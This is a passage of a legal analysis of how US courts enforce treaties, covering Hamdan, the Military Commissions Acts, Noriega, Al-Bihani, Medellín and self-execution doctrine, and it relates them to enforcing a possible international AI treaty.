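With Article 21 in force, the argument should still work even if the United States had never ratified the Geneva Conventions, provided that the rule on regularly constituted courts had become customary law. Article 21 refers to the law of war, not to treaties, and *Quirin* had drawn on custom to decide whether the saboteurs had committed an offence. On the majority's reasoning, Common Article 3 mattered because it belonged to the law of war. Ratification was good evidence of that but not essential.

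Getting five votes would have been harder if the rule in Common Article 3 had rested on custom alone, because Kennedy's vote would have been in doubt. The United States had declined to ratify a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but in Part VI-D-iv four justices relied on the protocol's Article 75 and treated its right to be present at one's trial as customary law. Kennedy would not join them. He wrote that the Court should be reluctant to decide unnecessarily whether Article 75 was binding when the government had chosen not to join the protocol. One of his reasons for treating Common Article 3 as part of the law of war was that the United States had ratified the treaty containing it.

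Finally, the government could have disputed premise 3 by arguing that "law of war" in Article 21 means only the old body of military practice governing which people and crimes a commission could try. It would have needed this narrower meaning because it could hardly have denied that the Geneva Conventions belong to the law of war in the ordinary sense. That reading would have excluded treaty rules on how to organise a court, and it would have given Thomas's point about "offenders or offenses" more support.

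Hamdan would probably still have won on this point. Kennedy had "no doubt" that Common Article 3 was part of the law of war as Article 21 uses the term, both because the United States had ratified it and because the War Crimes Act, a federal criminal statute from 1996, treated violations of it as war crimes. Justices David Souter, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Breyer joined this part of his concurrence. Stevens had reached the same conclusion in the main opinion, but with almost no argument, because nobody had contested it. A lawyer arguing that a general statutory phrase covers some other treaty will therefore get little help from *Hamdan* if the government objects.

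### A 1950 statute and a 1955 ratification

This was a bold use of a general phrase, given when Congress enacted it. Congress first wrote "law of war" into the statute in 1916 and re-enacted it in May 1950. Diplomats had completed the Geneva Conventions in August 1949, but the United States did not ratify them until 1955. When Congress passed Article 21, the country therefore had no treaty obligation under Common Article 3 to carry out.

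The Justice Department argued that a provision from 1916 could not "implement" or "execute" a treaty that the country joined decades later. (Its brief gave the date of ratification as 1956, the year the Conventions came into force for the United States.) The majority mentioned the statute's dates in a footnote but did not answer the argument.

Whether "law of war" in Article 21 includes later treaty obligations depends on whether the statute incorporates international law statically or dynamically. Static incorporation adopts the law as it stood when Congress passed the statute, while dynamic incorporation also adopts later changes. Congress passed Article 21 in 1950, so a static reading would have excluded the treaty obligations that the United States accepted in 1955, and Hamdan would have had to show that an equivalent rule already existed in 1950. The 1929 Convention had nothing like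 Common Article 3, and customary law then had few rules for conflicts that were not between states.

The majority's conclusion assumes a dynamic reading, and there are good reasons for one. According to *Quirin*, Congress chose in 1916 to adopt the common law that military tribunals applied instead of listing offences in detail. Common law changes as courts and governments develop it, so a Congress that adopts it must expect change. Thomas called the common law of war "evolutionary in nature" when he argued that it covered conspiracy. He could not easily have argued that the law of war could grow to include new crimes but not new protections for the accused.

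The War Crimes Act let Kennedy rely less on the dynamic reading. Congress extended that statute to Common Article 3 in 1997, long after ratification, so by the time of Hamdan's trial both houses had recognised the article's place in the law of war. A court applying a treaty that no later statute mentions would have to rely on the general phrase alone.

Dynamic incorporation also shifts power from the House of Representatives to the Senate. When the Senate consented to the Geneva Conventions and President Eisenhower ratified them, they changed what an existing statute required of future Presidents, without a vote in the House. The House could reverse that change only by persuading the Senate to amend the statute with it.

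## How Congress and later courts limited the Hamdan route

Hamdan won because a statute tied military commissions to the law of war, so Congress could reverse the result by changing the statute. The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2006. In September the White House (2006) sent Congress a draft bill, presented as a response to the decision. Congress then passed the *Military Commissions Act of 2006*, which President Bush signed on 17 October. Curtis Bradley's *The Military Commissions Act, Habeas Corpus, and the Geneva Conventions* (2007) gives the votes as 250 to 170 in the House and 65 to 34 in the Senate. The Senate vote was one short of the two thirds needed to approve a treaty.

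### The Military Commissions Act of 2006

The Act authorised the President to set up commissions under a new chapter 47A of the US Code to try "alien unlawful enemy combatants", a category that expressly included members of al Qaeda and the Taliban. Its most important change for Hamdan's argument was a sentence added to Article 21: "This section does not apply to a military commission established under chapter 47A". It added a similar exception to Article 36(b), the source of Hamdan's other winning argument. The new commissions drew their authority from chapter 47A, so a defendant could no longer argue that Article 21 made that authority depend on the law of war.

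The Act did not repeal Article 21. It preserved whatever other power the President has to convene commissions in occupied territory or under martial law, and *Hamdan*'s reading of Article 21 should still govern those commissions.

Congress also addressed the treaty directly, declaring that each new commission "is a regularly constituted court" and gives all the judicial guarantees that Common Article 3 requires. This is hard to reconcile with how Senator John Warner, one of the bill's negotiators, described it to his colleagues. According to Carlos Vázquez (2007), in *The Military Commissions Act, the Geneva Conventions, and the Courts*, Warner said that the bill did not settle compliance with Common Article 3 as a matter of law, because doing so would amount to reinterpreting the treaty and could encourage other countries to do the same. Congress can tell American courts how to treat a commission,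 but it cannot decide for the other parties what the Conventions mean.

Two further provisions restricted who could rely on the Conventions. One barred defendants before the new commissions from invoking them "as a source of rights". The other, Section 5, barred everyone, including citizens, from doing so in any habeas corpus case or other civil action to which the United States or one of its officials or soldiers was a party.

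In *Hamdan*, Justice Kennedy had relied in part on the War Crimes Act's general reference to Common Article 3. In Section 6, Congress replaced that reference with a list of nine crimes, including torture, murder and hostage-taking. The list does not include sentencing someone in an irregular court.

Finally, section 7 stripped federal courts of jurisdiction over habeas petitions from foreigners whom the government held as enemy combatants.

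### What Boumediene and the 2009 Act changed

The Supreme Court struck down Section 7 by a 5–4 vote in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). It held that prisoners at Guantanamo have a constitutional right to habeas corpus, and that the limited review Congress had offered them was not an adequate substitute. The Constitution allows Congress to suspend habeas corpus only during a rebellion or invasion, and Congress had not claimed to be suspending it.

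The Court did not rule on section 5, and it expressly declined to decide what law governed the prisoners' detention. So although the prisoners could go to court again, they had gained no new right to rely on the Geneva Conventions there. Lower courts have continued to enforce a separate part of section 7 that bars most of the prisoners' other lawsuits, such as claims for damages over their treatment.

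In 2009 a Democratic Congress rewrote the rules for military commissions. It dropped the declaration about Common Article 3 and softened the restriction on defendants, who are now barred only from invoking the Conventions "as a basis for a private right of action". FindLaw's *A First Look at the Military Commissions Act of 2009 Part Three* called the change "both a symbolic and substantive step forward". The new wording leaves more room for a defence, because a private right of action is a right to bring a lawsuit, which a person on trial is not doing. A defendant can at least argue that the treaty limits how a commission may try him.

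But the 2009 Act did not restore the link to Article 21, and it left section 5 unchanged. A defendant who raises Common Article 3 today has to find another reason why it limits the commission's authority.

### Noriega and section 5

Manuel Noriega, the former military ruler of Panama, brought the clearest test of section 5. American forces took him to Florida after invading Panama in 1989, and a jury convicted him of drug offences in 1992. The district judge then declared him a prisoner of war and wrote that he believed the Third Geneva Convention was self-executing. As Noriega's release approached in 2007, France requested his extradition because a French court had convicted him in his absence of laundering drug money. Noriega petitioned for habeas corpus, arguing that Article 118 of the Convention required the United States to send him home.

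In *Noriega v. Pastrana* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, ruled against Noriega in an opinion by Judge Jane Restani. Noriega had tried to avoid section 5 by arguing that he was not claiming individual rights, only enforcing the Convention against the officials it bound. Restani replied that a demand for repatriation under Article 118 was a claim of right. She did not decide whether the Conventions were self-executing, because even if they were, Congress could remove their domestic effect by a later statute. In her view, *Boumediene* did not help him either, because section 5 left him free to seek habeas corpus and at most changed one of the rules he could rely on.

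Her reading of the text is convincing, but some of her supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. She quoted a House committee report stating that courts could not treat the Conventions as a source of rights "directly or indirectly", but that report was about the Bush administration's original bill. Vázquez notes that the enacted version does not purport to bar "indirect" reliance on the Conventions.

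The difference bears on *Hamdan* because Hamdan had relied on the Conventions indirectly, as a limit on a power that a statute granted. A prisoner with a similar statute might argue that section 5 does not apply because he is invoking the Conventions as a limit on the government's power, not as a source of rights. Vázquez raised this possibility about the parallel restriction on commission defendants, along with the objection that if the government may not treat a prisoner in a certain way, the prisoner has a right not to be treated that way. *Noriega* did not settle the point, because an extradition statute and a treaty with France gave the government its authority over Noriega, and neither made that authority depend on the Geneva Conventions.

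Restani also held that the extradition complied with the Convention, which allows a country to transfer a prisoner of war to another party that is willing and able to apply it. France was a party and had given specific information about the rights Noriega would have. Noriega would therefore have lost even without section 5. Collin Mathias argues in *Judge Restani and the Geneva Conventions in United States Law* that this second ground protects the decision from doubts about whether section 5 is valid.

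The Supreme Court refused to hear Noriega's appeal in January 2010. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Scalia, dissented from the refusal in *Noriega v. Pastrana* (2010). He wanted the Court to decide whether section 5 was consistent with the constitutional guarantee of habeas corpus, though he did not say that Noriega should win. If section 5 was inconsistent with that guarantee, the Court could then decide whether the Geneva Conventions are self-executing and judicially enforceable, which it had left open in *Hamdan*. Thomas thought the case suitable because the military-justice provisions that the *Hamdan* majority had relied on did not govern it. The United States extradited Noriega that April, and the question about the Conventions is still open.

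### Did Congress take the Conventions out of domestic law?

In Section 5, Congress may have ended any force the Geneva Conventions had as domestic law, or it may only have stopped certain people from relying on them in certain cases.

Vázquez, a law professor at Georgetown, took the second view. He argued that the Conventions remain in full force and that section 5 does not apply to criminal prosecutions or lawsuits between private parties. Suppose an American official takes an internee's belongings and sells them. If the internee sues the buyer, the court may have to decide whether the Fourth Geneva Convention allowed the seizure. The administration's original bill would have kept the Conventions out of that case too. Its heading was "Rights Not Judicially Enforceable", but Congress adopted "Treaty Obligations Not Establishing Grounds for Certain Claims".

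Vázquez also made a constitutional argument against the broader view. He argued that the Supremacy Clause was meant to prevent the friction with other countries that follows when the United States breaks a treaty. In his view, Congress may repudiate a treaty openly, because it then has to accept the diplomatic consequences, but it may not leave a self-executing treaty in force while stopping courts from enforcing it. If Congress tried, he thought courts could disregard the statute and enforce the treaty.

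According to Mathias, Bradley called Vázquez's account of the Supremacy Clause "overly broad" because the framers were concerned about treaty violations by the states, not by Congress. Bradley also pointed to human rights treaties that the Senate and the President had declared not self-executing when the United States joined them. Courts have accepted those declarations and treated the treaties as unenforceable.

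Bradley has the stronger argument on this point, at least under existing precedent. His examples differ slightly from section 5, since those treaties never had domestic force to lose. But the last-in-time rule lets Congress override a treaty provision entirely, so Congress can probably also take the smaller step of blocking some claims based on that provision. Vázquez is right that the smaller step is politically easier, but no court has treated that as a reason to strike it down.

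Vázquez's narrower reading fits section 5 better. Congress would have had little reason to specify types of proceedings and parties if it had meant to remove the Conventions from domestic law altogether. Even the judges who read section 5 broadly have qualified their statements. Restani wrote that Congress had superseded the Conventions' domestic effect "in actions such as this". Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 2010 that Congress had "effectively unexecuted them, at least for habeas matters of this kind".

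### Al-Bihani and a statute with no reference

Kavanaugh wrote those words in the case of Ghaleb Al-Bihani, a Yemeni who had worked as a cook for a paramilitary brigade allied with the Taliban. He sought release from Guantanamo, arguing that the international law of war did not allow the United States to keep holding him. The government relied on the September 2001 resolution authorizing the use of force, which did not mention the law of war.

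In January 2010 a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the detainee in *Al Bihani v. Obama*. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, joined by Judge Kavanaugh, wrote that nothing in the 2001 resolution authorizing military force or the later detention statutes suggested that Congress wanted the laws of war to limit the President's war powers. She reasoned that Congress had not implemented those laws "as a whole", so they were "not a source of authority for U.S. courts".

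This went further than the government had asked. The Obama administration had argued that the law of war helped define its detention power, and Lawfare's *Reflections on Al-Bihani* called the ruling surprising partly for that reason. Opinio Juris' *D.C. Circuit Speaks on Gitmo Habeas Merits* (2010) called the statement "sweeping" and "gratuitous". JURIST's *DC Circuit upholds broad presidential authority to detain terrorism suspects* (2010) reported that the third judge agreed that Al-Bihani should lose but questioned this part of the reasoning.

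Al-Bihani asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused in August 2010, but seven of its judges signed a short statement explaining that the panel had not needed to discuss international law to reach its decision. Their statement made that discussion dictum, a comment that does not bind later courts. Brown wrote separately to defend the discussion. Kavanaugh (2010), in *Al-Bihani v. Obama*, defended it at much greater length, while accepting that Al-Bihani would lose even if international law did limit the President's authority.

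The passage is still a useful warning about the limits of *Hamdan*. Article 21 mentions the law of war but concerns trials. Al-Bihani was challenging his detention, so *Hamdan* gave him no statutory condition to invoke. Two judges, one of whom now sits on the Supreme Court, refused to read such a condition into a general grant of power. In December 2011 Congress supplied some of the missing text by affirming that the military may detain such prisoners "pending disposition under the law of war". This gives a prisoner today a better textual argument than Al-Bihani had, although section 5 is still an obstacle to claims based on the Geneva Conventions.

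### Al Warafi and the Army's own rules

Mukhtar Al Warafi, another Yemeni at Guantanamo, had more success getting a court to consider the Conventions. He said he had served the Taliban as a medic. Under the First Geneva Convention, a country may hold captured full-time military medics only as long as other prisoners need their care, and must otherwise send them back.

Section 5 prevented Al Warafi from relying on that Convention as a source of rights, so he also relied on Army Regulation 190-8. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps issued this regulation jointly in 1997 to govern the treatment of prisoners. Its stated purpose, as quoted in *Taking Liberties* (Morris, Adar and colleagues, 2008), is to implement "international law, both customary and codified", on the subject. Its rule on deciding who is a prisoner of war refers to Articles 4 and 5 of the Third Geneva Convention by number.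 Its rules on captured medics similarly draw on the First Convention.

In *Al Warafi v. Obama* (2013), the D.C. Circuit held that the regulation is domestic law, and that a prisoner can use it in a habeas case to the extent that it explicitly entitles him to release. To decide whether it did, the judges had to interpret the Convention articles it incorporated. Al Warafi still lost. He had not shown that he qualified as a full-time medic, largely because he had neither the identity card nor the armband that the Convention prescribes.

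So a court can apply a treaty rule through a domestic text even while section 5 is in force. The text need not be a statute, but it must be specific. Al-Bihani asked the court to read the whole law of war into a resolution that never mentioned it, whereas Al Warafi could point to a regulation that adopted particular articles on medics.

A regulation is even easier to change than a statute. In 2020 a federal district judge relied on another part of Army Regulation 190-8 to order that a panel of American and neutral doctors examine Mohammed al-Qahtani, a Saudi prisoner with severe mental illness, to see whether he qualified for repatriation. In January 2021 the Secretary of the Army exempted Guantanamo prisoners from that part of the regulation without needing a vote in Congress.

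Courts can therefore enforce a treaty this way only as long as Congress, or the agency that wrote the rule, leaves the reference to the treaty in place. The United States can remove the reference without withdrawing from the treaty or admitting a breach. While Congress was closing Hamdan's route in 2006, Senator John McCain assured the Senate that the Geneva Conventions were "preserved intact". If courts could apply an AI treaty only through a reference in some other statute, Congress could end that enforcement by deleting the reference with an ordinary majority.

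## Self-executing and non-self-executing treaties

Someone who invokes a self-executing treaty does not need a domestic text to bring it in, as Hamdan and Al Warafi both did for the Geneva Conventions. If an AI treaty were self-executing, American courts could apply its rules as federal law as soon as it took effect. Congress could stop them only by overriding the treaty or restricting the claims that people can base on it.

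### What "self-executing" means

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court defined a self-executing treaty as one with "automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification". A non-self-executing treaty creates no law that American courts can enforce until Congress passes implementing legislation. A treaty can contain both self-executing and non-self-executing articles. The distinction also applies to executive agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

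A non-self-executing treaty still binds the United States internationally, as every justice in *Medellín* accepted.

Whether a treaty is self-executing is also a separate question from whether it gives individuals rights. If a self-executing treaty moved the sea boundary between the United States and Canada, a judge would have to use the new line to decide where American fishing rules applied, but the treaty would not give any fisherman a right against the government. Conversely, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights consists largely of individual rights, but American courts do not enforce it directly because the Senate declared its main articles non-self-executing.

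Even a person who benefits from a self-executing treaty may have no right of action. McKesson, an American company, sued Iran for taking its stake in a dairy business after the 1979 revolution, relying on a treaty of amity that promised compensation for such losses. As Hathaway, McElroy and Solow recount in *International Law at a Crossroads*, the D.C. Circuit accepted in 2008 that the treaty was self-executing but held that McKesson could not sue under it, because the treaty did not specify how a company was to obtain compensation. (McKesson won in 2012, after the court concluded that Iranian law let it sue.)

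Older cases are a poor guide to these distinctions because judges rarely drew them. Hathaway and colleagues found at least 22 cases between 1790 and 1947 in which the Supreme Court let private litigants enforce treaty rights. If a treaty gave someone a right to property or to payment of a debt, the Court usually assumed that the treaty was self-executing and that the person could sue.

The *Treaty-Following AI* proposal uses "self-executing" in a different, technical sense, to describe a mechanism in which states build AI agents that refuse instructions that would breach a treaty.

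### One article, two readings

The doctrine comes from two cases about the same sentence in the 1819 treaty in which Spain agreed to cede Florida to the United States. The sentence, in Article 8, protected people who held land under Spanish grants. In the English text, grants made before 24 January 1818 "shall be ratified and confirmed to the persons in possession of the lands".

In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), two men claimed land east of the Mississippi under a Spanish grant from 1804. The American government maintained that it had already bought the area from France in 1803, and Chief Justice John Marshall deferred to it on the boundary dispute. He then considered whether Article 8 made the grant valid anyway.

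Marshall began with the ordinary view that a treaty is a contract between nations, which each government then carries out. But the American Constitution, he wrote, makes a treaty law, so courts must treat it like a statute "whenever it operates of itself". If a party instead promises in the treaty to perform some act, the promise is addressed to the political branches, and Congress must carry it out before courts can apply it. Marshall read "shall be ratified and confirmed" as such a promise. He thought the article would have taken effect directly if it had said that the grants "are hereby confirmed". Congress had not confirmed this grant, so the claimants lost.

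Four years later Juan Percheman, a former Spanish officer, claimed 2,000 acres in East Florida that the Spanish governor had granted him for helping to defend St Augustine. In *United States v. Percheman* (1833), Marshall used a translation of the Spanish text of Article 8, which said the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed". The Spanish and English texts were both originals, and he thought the English could have the same meaning. He now held that the treaty confirmed the grants "by force of the instrument itself" and affirmed the judgment for Percheman.

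Besides the translation, Marshall relied on the law of nations, under which a country that acquired territory left private property alone. Percheman would therefore have kept his land even if the treaty had not mentioned it. Spain had asked for Article 8 to make landowners more secure, and the article would have done the opposite if it had made their titles depend on a future act of Congress.

*Percheman* is a slightly awkward example of a treaty working without legislation. Article 8 supplied the rule of decision, but people could not sue the United States without its consent. The court could hear Percheman's case only because Congress had passed a statute in 1830 to settle the remaining Florida claims.

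Marshall later abandoned the conclusion he reached in *Foster* but kept the test, which courts still use. The test doesn't specify whose understanding counts. "The terms of the stipulation" could mean what the two countries agreed to, or what the President and Senate thought they were approving.

### Medellín v. Texas

A Texas court sentenced José Medellín to death for his part in the 1993 rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. He was a Mexican national, and the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified. They did not. He first raised the violation after his direct appeal had failed, and the Texas courts held that he was too late.

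Mexico then sued the United States in the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and won the 2004 *Avena* judgment, which covered 51 Mexican nationals. The judgment required the United States to provide review of their cases "by means of its own choosing", even if state rules treated the claims as late. Medellín went back to court and argued that the judgment was itself federal law.

Medellín had to combine several treaties to make his argument. In the Optional Protocol to the Vienna Convention, the United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about the Convention. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party. The ICJ's Statute, which is annexed to the Charter, makes a judgment binding between the parties. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Convention itself gave Medellín enforceable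 rights, so the case depended on the legal effect of the ICJ's judgment.

Six justices voted against Medellín, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote for five of them. He read the Optional Protocol as granting only jurisdiction, since a country can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to obey it. The duty to obey came from Article 94. Roberts accepted the executive branch's view that "undertakes to comply" is a promise of future action by the political branches, and noted that Article 94 does not provide that a country "shall" or "must" comply.

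The argument from the verb is weak on its own. Justice Breyer, in dissent, cited a 1939 dictionary that defined "undertake" as putting oneself under an obligation. He also pointed to the equally authentic Spanish text of the Charter, "compromete a cumplir", which he read as a present commitment to perform. Marshall had changed his mind in *Percheman* because of the same kind of evidence. Justice Stevens, who voted with the majority but did not join its opinion, thought the English words fitted neither category well.

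Roberts's better argument was based on the remedy the Charter provides. If a country disobeys an ICJ judgment, the other party may go to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The President and the Senate knew this when they accepted the Charter. If ICJ judgments were automatically federal law, American courts would have to enforce them immediately, leaving the United States "nothing to veto".

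Breyer answered that the Security Council provision concerns governments that have decided not to comply, whereas President Bush wanted to comply. He added that Congress could block a judgment by statute. But a self-executing judgment would bind the courts even under a President who opposed it, and passing a statute is much harder than casting a veto in the Security Council. The Senate of 1945 probably did not mean to give up that much control.

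The majority also relied on the ICJ Statute, under which only countries can be parties to cases, and on the executive branch's consistent view that these treaties did not create domestic law. Neither Medellín nor his supporters could name a country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding domestic law. Roberts was also troubled that American courts would have to enforce an ICJ judgment even if they thought it was wrong, as the Supreme Court thought *Avena* was.

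Lawyers can quote *Medellín* both for and against the view that a treaty needs explicit language to have domestic effect. Roberts wrote that it was "a caricature" to say he required particular words, and that courts need only decide whether a treaty's terms reflect a decision by the President and Senate to give it domestic effect. Later in the opinion, he wrote that a President who wants that effect can ensure that the treaty contains "language plainly providing for domestic enforceability".

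Stevens gave more practical guidance by comparing treaties. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has not ratified, decisions of a special seabed chamber are enforceable like judgments of a country's highest court. That wording would probably satisfy any of the justices that the provision is self-executing. By contrast, the parties to a 1951 convention on plant pests "undertake to adopt the legislative, technical and administrative measures" it specifies, which is plainly a promise to act later.

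### Why the President's memorandum failed

In February 2005 Bush stated in a memorandum that the United States would meet its obligations by having state courts give effect to *Avena*. His administration argued that treaties requiring compliance implicitly authorized the President to bring it about.

Roberts replied that a treaty obligation can become domestic law in two ways. The President can make a self-executing treaty with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, or Congress can pass a statute to implement a non-self-executing treaty. Both ways require the President to act with legislators. If a President could convert such a treaty into domestic law by memorandum, he would be making law alone.

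Roberts also placed the memorandum in the weakest category of Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* framework, which covers presidential actions that defy Congress. He reasoned that the Senate had consented to these treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect, and so had implicitly forbidden the President to give them any. This is the least convincing part of the opinion. The Senate had attached no declaration on self-execution to the Charter, so Roberts had to infer its understanding from the text, and then infer the prohibition from that. He could have rejected the memorandum simply because no law authorised it.

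The Court also rejected the administration's fallback argument, which relied on the claims-settlement cases. Medellín invoked the President's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Roberts answered that this duty lets a President execute laws but not make them, and that *Avena* was not domestic law.

The ruling left the President free to carry out a non-self-executing treaty by other lawful means. Roberts mentioned that a federal agency had issued a regulation to comply with a 1984 ICJ judgment on the boundary between American and Canadian waters in the Gulf of Maine. A President who already has a suitable statutory power can therefore use it to keep a treaty promise, even if the treaty adds nothing to that power.

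Congress passed no statute to implement *Avena*, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. In 2004, Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another Mexican national covered by the judgment, citing the ICJ's ruling among his reasons.

### Breyer's alternative

Justice Breyer, joined in dissent by Justices Souter and Ginsburg, thought the majority was searching treaties for words that negotiators have little reason to write. Unlike Britain, for example, the Netherlands can absorb many treaties directly into its domestic law. Diplomats from different systems would gain little by arguing over a clause on self-execution that mattered mainly to American judges.

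Dissenting in *Medellín v. Texas*, Justice Breyer listed 29 cases in which the Supreme Court had held or assumed that treaty provisions were self-executing, on subjects from inheritance to trademarks. He knew of only two in which it had found a provision non-self-executing, one of them *Foster*. Chief Justice Roberts replied for the majority that the federal appeals courts had regularly found treaties non-self-executing.

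Breyer would have asked whether a provision addresses the political branches or the courts, and he drew several considerations from the older cases:

- **Subject.** A promise of peace is for the political branches, while rights to own property, run a business or recover for an injury are ordinary work for judges.
- **Precision.** A provision is more likely to be self-executing if it gives people specific rights and sets standards that a judge can apply.
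- **Consequences.** It is less likely to be self-executing if courts would have to invent a cause of action, or if enforcement would provoke a constitutional dispute or a conflict with another branch.

Breyer also considered the treaty's text and drafting history, but as evidence on these points. On this approach, he would have enforced *Avena*, because judges routinely decide whether an error in criminal procedure harmed a defendant, Texas law already provided a proceeding for doing so, and the President favoured enforcement.

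Roberts objected that Breyer's approach was "arrestingly indeterminate" and that senators would not know what they were voting for. The objection is fair, especially since Breyer thought the same treaty provision might make some ICJ judgments enforceable and not others. But as Breyer's comparison of legal systems suggests, most treaty texts don't specify whether they are self-executing, and a judge who then looks for the intentions of the President and Senate has to rely on much the same clues as Breyer did.

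### The current test and the Senate's declarations

The usual summary of the law is now § 310 of the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 2018. Courts often rely on such restatements, though they are not law.

Under § 310 of the *Restatement*, a court asks whether a provision's text and context, together with other treaty materials, fit an understanding by the President and Senate that American courts could enforce it directly. The court considers whether the provision is precise and obligatory enough for judges to apply, and whether it was meant to take effect immediately or to await further measures by the political branches. The *Restatement* adopts no general presumption for or against self-execution. Regardless of these considerations, a provision is non-self-executing to the extent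 that the Constitution requires legislation to implement it.

The previous *Restatement*, from 1987, tended to treat treaties as self-executing. Its notes suggested that a treaty obligation not to do something is generally self-executing, which would have helped anyone trying to enforce a ban on large training runs.

Under § 310, if the Senate's resolution of consent specifies whether a provision is self-executing, courts will defer to the resolution and don't need this analysis. In *Sosa*, the Supreme Court relied on the Senate's declaration to conclude that the treaty on civil and political rights created no obligations that federal courts could enforce.

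Declarations that a treaty *is* self-executing became common only after *Medellín*. Hathaway and colleagues counted more than a dozen treaties ratified with them in 2008, and some of these declarations separately addressed whether anyone could enforce the treaty in court. The executive branch now normally tells the Senate whether a treaty needs legislation, and the President usually waits for any necessary statute before ratifying. So a court would probably have an explicit statement on whether a new AI treaty is self-executing, and would not have to infer this from the treaty's wording.

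Some scholars doubt that declarations deserve so much weight. Ramsey (2015), a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the American treaty makers cannot make a treaty unenforceable merely because they want it to be. The Constitution directs judges to follow treaties, and a declaration that the other country never agreed to is arguably not part of the treaty.

The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in 1957. The Senate had consented to a treaty with Canada on sharing the water of the Niagara River, on condition that nobody develop the American share for power until Congress authorised it. The court held that this condition was a purely domestic matter, so it was not part of the treaty and had no legal force. The Supreme Court then set the decision aside because the dispute had become moot. Despite this argument, courts have since followed declarations of non-self-execution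 and will probably continue to do so.

### How lower courts have used Medellín

Hathaway and colleagues examined decisions from the three years after *Medellín* and concluded that lower courts had adopted a strong presumption against enforcing treaties. In *Mora v. New York* and *Gandara v. Bennett*, two federal appeals courts refused to let foreigners seek damages from officials who had not told them about their consular rights. In *Toor v. Holder*, a district court found a prisoner-transfer convention non-self-executing because it had no express language to rebut a presumption against self-execution.

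The change was clearest in the McKesson case. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled that American companies could sue under the treaty with Iran, reasoning that a treaty that creates property rights is meant to be enforced in court. After *Medellín*, it reversed itself on the same treaty and the same facts.

These cases are good evidence that judges became more reluctant, but only *Toor* was about self-execution. The others were about private rights and rights of action, and the courts relied on a footnote in *Medellín* where Roberts reported that several appeals courts presume that treaties do not create privately enforceable rights. The footnote was not necessary to the result, because Texas law had already given Medellín a way to bring his claim.

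A recent decision shows that *Medellín* can also help someone who wants to enforce a treaty. Louisiana law voids arbitration clauses in insurance contracts. A federal statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, protects state insurance laws from most Acts of Congress but does not mention treaties. So when a group of Lloyd's insurers tried to make a Louisiana property owner arbitrate, the outcome depended partly on whether the New York Convention, a 1958 arbitration treaty, was self-executing. If it worked only through an Act of Congress, Louisiana's law could defeat it.

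In *Certain Underwriters at Lloyds London v. 3131 Veterans Blvd LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that Article II(3) of the New York Convention is self-executing and that the insurers could insist on arbitration. It had reached the opposite conclusion in 1995 because Congress had passed an implementing statute. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Finds Provision of New York Convention Self-Executing*, the court now considered that precedent superseded by *Medellín*.

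This is a sensible application of *Medellín*, because Article II(3) is clearly addressed to judges. It provides that a court "shall" refer the parties to arbitration. Under the decision, a treaty provision can be self-executing even if Congress has passed implementing legislation. The ruling brought the Second Circuit into line with four other appeals courts on the outcome, as the law firm Debevoise noted in *Second Circuit Joins Other Circuits in Finding Insurance Arbitration Agreements Enforceable* (2025). But arbitration is a traditional subject for courts, so the ruling is weaker support for enforcing a security agreement between governments.

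### What a treaty cannot do without Congress

A treaty by itself probably cannot create a federal crime, spend public money or impose a tax, however clearly it is worded. Each of these limits rests on different legal authority.

In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), the Supreme Court threw out a libel prosecution of two newspaper editors, holding that Congress must make an act a crime and fix the punishment before a federal court can convict anyone of it. A federal judge in Connecticut applied the same idea to treaties in *The Over the Top* (1925), when the government tried to confiscate a British schooner over a sale of liquor at sea. The government relied partly on the Prohibition treaty with Britain that the Supreme Court later applied in *Cook*. The judge ruled that treaties do not enact a nation's criminal law, and that "for this purpose no treaty is self-executing".

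The Constitution does not state this rule, and early practice was less settled. In 1793 the government prosecuted Gideon Henfield, an American sailor, for serving on a French privateer, partly on the theory that he had violated American treaties with France's enemies. No statute covered his conduct. The judges supported the prosecution, but the jury acquitted him, and Congress passed a neutrality statute the next year. Modern practice consistently follows the rule. When the Senate consented to the Genocide Convention in 1986, it required the President to delay ratification until Congress had made genocide a federal crime, which it did in 1988.

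The rule that a treaty requiring spending is not self-executing has the firmest basis. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury except under "Appropriations made by Law", and a federal court in Michigan held in 1852 that a treaty requiring money is incomplete until Congress provides it. The House of Representatives had already claimed a right to decide whether to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain in 1796, before approving the money by 51 votes to 48. It is still unsettled whether Congress has a duty to fund a ratified treaty, but a court would be very unlikely to order the payment.

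The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to begin in the House, which has no vote on treaties. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Edwards v. Carter* (1978) that this "appears" to bar treaties from imposing taxes. The case was not about taxes, so the remark does not bind later courts. The limit also seems to apply only to treaties that raise taxes, because U.S. income tax treaties with dozens of countries reduce what people owe without a separate statute for each treaty.

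*Edwards* was about federal property. Sixty members of the House sued to stop President Carter from transferring the Panama Canal to Panama by treaty, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of such property. Two of the three judges ruled that this power was not exclusive and that a self-executing treaty could transfer the canal. They contrasted the property clause with the Constitution's more restrictive wording on appropriations.

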